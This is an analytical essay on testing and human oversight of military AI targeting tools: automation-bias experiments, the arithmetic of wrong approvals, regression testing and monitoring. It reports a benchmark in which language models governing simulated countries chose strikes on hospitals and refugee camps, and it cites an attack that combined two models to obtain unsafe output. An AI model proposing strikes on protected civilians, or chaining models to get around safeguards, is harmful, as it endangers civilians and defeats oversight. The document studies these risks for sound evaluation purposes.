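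Each army's choice of targets may matter more than its software. Israel decided to attack tens of thousands of people who wore no uniform at home and lived among civilians. Ukraine has mainly used Delta to find vehicles, guns and troops along a front from which many civilians have fled. A vision model can recognise a howitzer by its shape, but it can't reliably tell from someone's appearance whether they belong to an armed group. If the same share of nominated targets were wrong, far more civilians would therefore probably die in Gaza than on most of the Ukrainian front, though towns near the fighting and in occupied areas are exceptions.

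Limited ammunition acted as an informal check on strikes in both wars. The protection this gives civilians is incidental and lasts only until new supplies arrive. When Ukrainian batteries were short of shells, commanders had good reason to confirm a target before firing. An Israeli officer told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly because the air force wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources said American pressure was part of the reason.

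Leaders in both Israel and Ukraine believed that national survival was at stake. Because of the war, Israel shortened or removed existing checks, some by a written order issued within hours of the attack. In Ukraine, the war mostly exposed a lack of checks, because volunteers had given soldiers Delta before it was authorised for general use. The state's later reviews concentrated on security, compatibility and supply. They were useful, but by then the army could no longer do without Delta.

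Israel has continued to connect its forces through shared software. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* reports that during the later campaign against Iran and Lebanon, Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the IDF's Matzpen software unit, praised the fact that everyone from headquarters to the individual soldier had "the same system with the same data". The drawback, as with Maven, is that a false record reaches every unit at once.

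Much less is public about Russia. Its defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, and its troops have used Telegram and software written by volunteers to pass drone sightings to artillery crews. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I and so has the same duty as Ukraine to review new weapons, but it does not appear to have published a review or test result for any targeting software. Claims about automatic target recognition on Russian drones come largely from the drones' makers and state media. Ukrainian engineers who take apart a captured drone can identify its chips and sometimes its software, but they cannot tell from the wreck who approved the design or what tests it had passed.

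## Experiments on human checking and on model testing

Commanders often answer doubts about a tool's testing by saying that a person approves every output. Central Command has said this about Maven, and the Israeli military about its own tools. If people reliably caught a tool's mistakes, an armed force could shorten the reviews before use and lose little. Reports from wars rarely show how many mistakes people catch, but experiments can measure it. Other research examines how much software tests can establish and how long their results stay valid.

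### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias means acting on a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Some officers apparently made the second error when they expected Maven to flag old records. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example of this aversion, but the case fits only partly because Aegis could not identify the aircraft as an airliner.

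*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested the hypothesis that people's reliance on AI depends on how much they already know about it. The study surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

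The measure of background combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve probably describes mainly people who had used AI a lot, rather than people who understood how it worked.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. They had volunteered from a compulsory course of 529 students and could earn a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

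Each person compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. They answered first, then usually saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

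| Measure | Cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it excludes rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public). Cadets evidently followed wrong advice less often, although this finding is based on only 20 such mistakes by cadets.

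The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives little support to the role of AI exposure, because background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to. Skill at the task may matter more. With two possible answers, the public's 52 per cent in practice is hardly better than chance, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Timing may also matter, since the public sample did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets.

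The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups and concludes that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This figure is hard to accept, because only about half the recommendations were right, so people would have had to turn down roughly nine in ten good ones. The figure appears to count every easier round in which the AI was right and the person kept their first answer, even when that answer was already correct. Many of the participants, especially the cadets, had probably agreed with the AI from the start.

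The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been extensively tested. This information made almost no difference to the public sample. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested tool more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. If an armed force weakens its tests but still tells officers that a tool has passed them, it may mislead the officers who take testing most seriously.

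### From the laboratory to a headquarters

In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, everyone could see the evidence for the right answer, and comparing two tail shapes took only attention and a few seconds. The Patriot crews could not see the evidence they needed, and neither could the officers who approved the Minab strike if they looked only at the outdated record. Even a careful analyst needs new information to find out whether a barn shelters a family.

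Participants also gave an answer of their own before they saw the advice. An analyst using a target-nomination tool usually sees the software's label first, and may then look for features that fit it. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how often such an analyst would accept the software's mistakes. A headquarters could reduce this risk by showing analysts the video before the label for at least a sample of nominations.

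The time limits were shorter than the disputed 20-second checks reported from Gaza, but the experiment did not reproduce night shifts, fear of attack or the pressure of contradicting a general. Participants also worked alone. Kahn and colleagues recommend experiments with teams, and with sergeants and older officers, who may respond differently. They add that standing orders could require staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst who obeyed such an order would make the same wrong approvals even without personal bias.

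Surveys of serving officers come closer to the people who will use these tools, but they measure attitudes. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint experiment with officers at that college and its naval counterpart. The officers judged descriptions whose features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature mattered. Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* that technical, operational and oversight considerations together shaped the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

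In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he describes varying nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies, including how forces use them, for what outcomes and with what oversight. The service members' trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, how effective they seemed and whether regulators oversaw them. This suggests that removing oversight to speed up adoption could make some officers less willing to use the tools, as Steckler also argued.

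Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve tools they do not trust. For example, an officer may doubt a tool but still approve its output because the commander wants a target list by morning. Low trust scores in a survey are therefore weak evidence that officers will refuse a target nomination.

Experiments that always present advice also leave out the choice of whether to open the tool at all. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) separates this choice from reliance on the advice. The study interviewed 16 Americans who worked in medicine, law, journalism and public services, or who had studied people in those fields. Their reasons for using or not using AI included their own professional experience, doubts about the model, and liability if something went wrong. One lawyer objected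 that a court can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. The sample is small and entirely civilian, but the distinction applies to Maven, which most of Central Command's account holders used less than a few times a week in 2024.

All the officers and cadets in these studies were American. The results might be quite different in an army that trains its staff differently or punishes them for questioning a superior's choice of software.

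### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose that a tool makes N nominations, that a share p of them is correct, and that the people checking them catch a share d of the errors. The number of wrong nominations they approve is then:

wrong approvals = N × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If the tool nominates 1,000 targets and 90 per cent are correct, 100 are wrong. If the staff catch 70 per cent of these mistakes, they approve 30 wrong targets. If they become busier or more trusting and catch only 40 per cent, they approve 60. A new test of the software alone would give the same result as before, because the software has not changed.

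These figures are invented, but the formula shows why human approval is a poor substitute for a review before use. Suppose testing finds a fault in the tool, and the repair raises its accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent. Even staff who catch only 40 per cent of errors will then approve 12 wrong targets for every 1,000 the tool proposes. To get the same result from the unrepaired tool, they would have to catch 88 per cent of the errors in every batch, even when they are busiest.

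A better tool can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent but the share of its errors that staff catch falls from 70 to 40 per cent, staff still approve 30 wrong targets per 1,000 recommendations. A commander who looked only at the software's accuracy would expect that number to halve.

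Adding more checkers helps only if they notice different things. If three people each catch 40 per cent of errors independently, about 22 of the 100 errors go unnoticed. If all three work from the same record and miss the same errors, 60 go unnoticed, as with one checker. The three people in the lorry case were close to the second situation.

The formula leaves out correct nominations that people wrongly reject. Staff who catch 70 mistakes might also reject 90 of the 900 correct nominations. Their commander is more likely to hear about the launchers that escaped than about the farmers who survived, and may tell the staff to approve more quickly. Cautious checking is therefore hard to sustain unless someone counts both kinds of error.

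The share of false nominations that staff catch, d, is the least known number in the public record. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why, because, as with Maven, the rejection rate alone cannot show whether anyone is really checking. A headquarters could measure d directly by mixing known false nominations into an exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

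### A benchmark in a simulated war

Model testing is meant to measure the tool's own error rate before anyone relies on it. Even defining an error is difficult when a language model proposes military action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simplified the problem by giving models a fixed menu of actions and counting how often they chose a target that the law of war protects.

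Toby Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. He set 10 of each model's crises in the South China Sea, 10 in Eastern Europe and 10 in the Middle East. In each crisis, six copies of one model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns. Each copy chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from messages to air strikes. Five of the strike options were against military targets, five against "dual-use" ones such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp. After each turn, another model summarised events for all the players.

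| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

If each country used all its actions, a simulation contained 252 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of them, compared with about 0.4 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Even LLaMA-3.1 had about a one-in-three chance of looking harmless in a single simulation, so a short demonstration to a general would be a poor test.

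Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 and one on a hospital as 210. The average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed some of the worst choices. The location of the crisis made little difference.

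The number of civilian strikes differed clearly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o's average fell between the other two, but 30 simulations were too few to distinguish it from either. The totals for dual-use strikes, which can be lawful, did not differ significantly.

These results do not predict what a model would recommend in a headquarters. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and each model played against copies of itself, so one aggressive choice could provoke another. The study had no human players for comparison. The three models are now out of date, and nobody had adapted them for military use. The benchmark does show that replacing one model with another can change how often a system proposes something unlawful, even when the instructions stay the same.

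### Why test results expire

Testers can also use the rule applied earlier to Ukrainian nominations, three divided by the number of error-free trials, to estimate how much evidence a new version needs. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a tool's error rate is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 independent trials without an error. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 1 per cent would complete 300 trials without an error only about 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). For an error rate below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 error-free trials. If they find one error, they need about 475 trials to support the 1 per cent claim.

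The trials must be independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred frames from ten drone flights may amount to little more than ten trials, because neighbouring frames show the same lorry in the same light. Ten trials without an error would still be consistent with a true error rate as high as 26 per cent. Someone must also know the right answer in each trial. For a target, that may mean finding later pictures or a report from the ground.

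A test result can become outdated in three ways. The developer may replace the model that was tested. The data may change, for example when snow covers the fields or the enemy starts building decoys. Or the unit may give the tool a new task, such as nominating targets when testers had examined only its summaries. The old evidence may still be informative, but someone has to explain why it should apply to the new situation.

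Richard and colleagues build their paper around that explanation. They describe assurance as a claim about a system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. They reviewed 26 documents, mainly from the American, British and NATO militaries, and extracted 240 testing practices. From these they identified eight assumptions that testers make, including that repeated trials are independent and that a result stays valid until someone declares a change.

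The paper argues that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent chooses which databases to query, carries out a chain of steps, and may remember earlier work. An early difference can alter every later step, so two identical requests may produce different plans. In one of the paper's imagined cases, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses, which the new officer cannot distinguish from observations. The agent now behaves differently from the one testers examined, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new review.

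Testing each part separately may not reveal whether they are safe together. In an experiment that the paper cites, an attacker obtained unsafe output in 43 per cent of attempts by using two models together, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The models were combined with hostile intent, so the figure does not apply to an ordinary headquarters, but the experiment shows that two models approved separately can be unsafe together.

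The paper is mostly a logical analysis. It includes no tests of a military system, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. It does not cover conventional machine learning, such as the vision model in the lorry case, or chatbots that answer a single question and retain nothing. Its argument applies most directly to projects like Agent Network, for which the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in June 2026.

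They think testers can still support narrower claims. Testers might show that an agent is reliable for a stated role in stated conditions, or that separate software blocks certain actions unless a person has authorised them. Testers can examine each step an agent took as well as its final answer, since a plan that looks sound may rest on a query to the wrong database.

### Regression tests and monitoring

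The staff time needed for repeated testing depends largely on how often testers must establish the right answers afresh. Suppose that three new models arrive each month and that testers must run 300 trials of each model in each of four types of terrain. That makes 3,600 trials a month. If establishing the right answer takes ten minutes per trial, the work takes 600 hours a month, or about four full-time staff. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 40 staff, close to the entire permitted staff of DOT&E.

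Regression tests avoid most of the work of collecting cases and determining the correct answers, because testers do it once and run every new version of a model on the same set. Each run may take a computer a few hours. If the set already existed, the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models would leave time for a serious test of a vision model's accuracy. Otherwise, testers would spend much of the month collecting cases.

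Reusing a set of test cases saves work only while the cases stay secret and still resemble the war. If developers see them, they may train the model to pass without improving it elsewhere. A set from last summer contains no snow and none of this month's decoys, so testers have to keep adding new cases. A quicker method is to run the old and new versions on recent data and examine only the cases where they disagree. This finds many new faults with little work, but it misses cases where both versions make the same mistake.

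Agents need a different kind of regression test because a correct agent may not give the same answer twice. Richard and colleagues recommend running each task repeatedly to measure how much the results normally vary, then looking for changes beyond that range. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it a sample of the live system's inputs. If their outputs differ, the live agent's accumulated memory may be the cause. The live agent may also have improved, so a person still has to judge which is right.

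Monitoring a tool in use can detect changes that no fixed test set contains. Suppose a separate team checks 100 randomly chosen nominations a day against fresh evidence and raises an alarm if it finds four or more errors. While the tool's error rate is 1 per cent, the team will raise a false alarm on about one day in 54. If the rate jumps to 5 per cent, the team has about a 74 per cent chance of noticing on the first day. But if the tool makes 1,000 nominations that day, about 50 of them will be wrong. A test before use can prevent such harm altogether, whereas monitoring shortens the period in which it occurs.

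Automatic monitoring is cheaper but measures less. Software can report that an agent is querying different databases or that a vision model's scores have shifted, but this doesn't show whether the outputs are correct. If a database has wrongly listed a school as a barracks for seven years, the error won't cause any change in the behaviour of a tool that relies on it. An alarm that keeps adjusting to recent behaviour can also miss a slow decline, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals as normal.

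Richard and colleagues therefore want test evidence to expire under set conditions. A change of model or a measured change in behaviour could end an approval, and a named official would be responsible for renewing it. They borrow partly from the regulation of medical devices, where American regulators can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. A military tester could likewise agree beforehand that a new map display needs only regression tests, while a new language model or target-nomination function needs fresh trials with real users.
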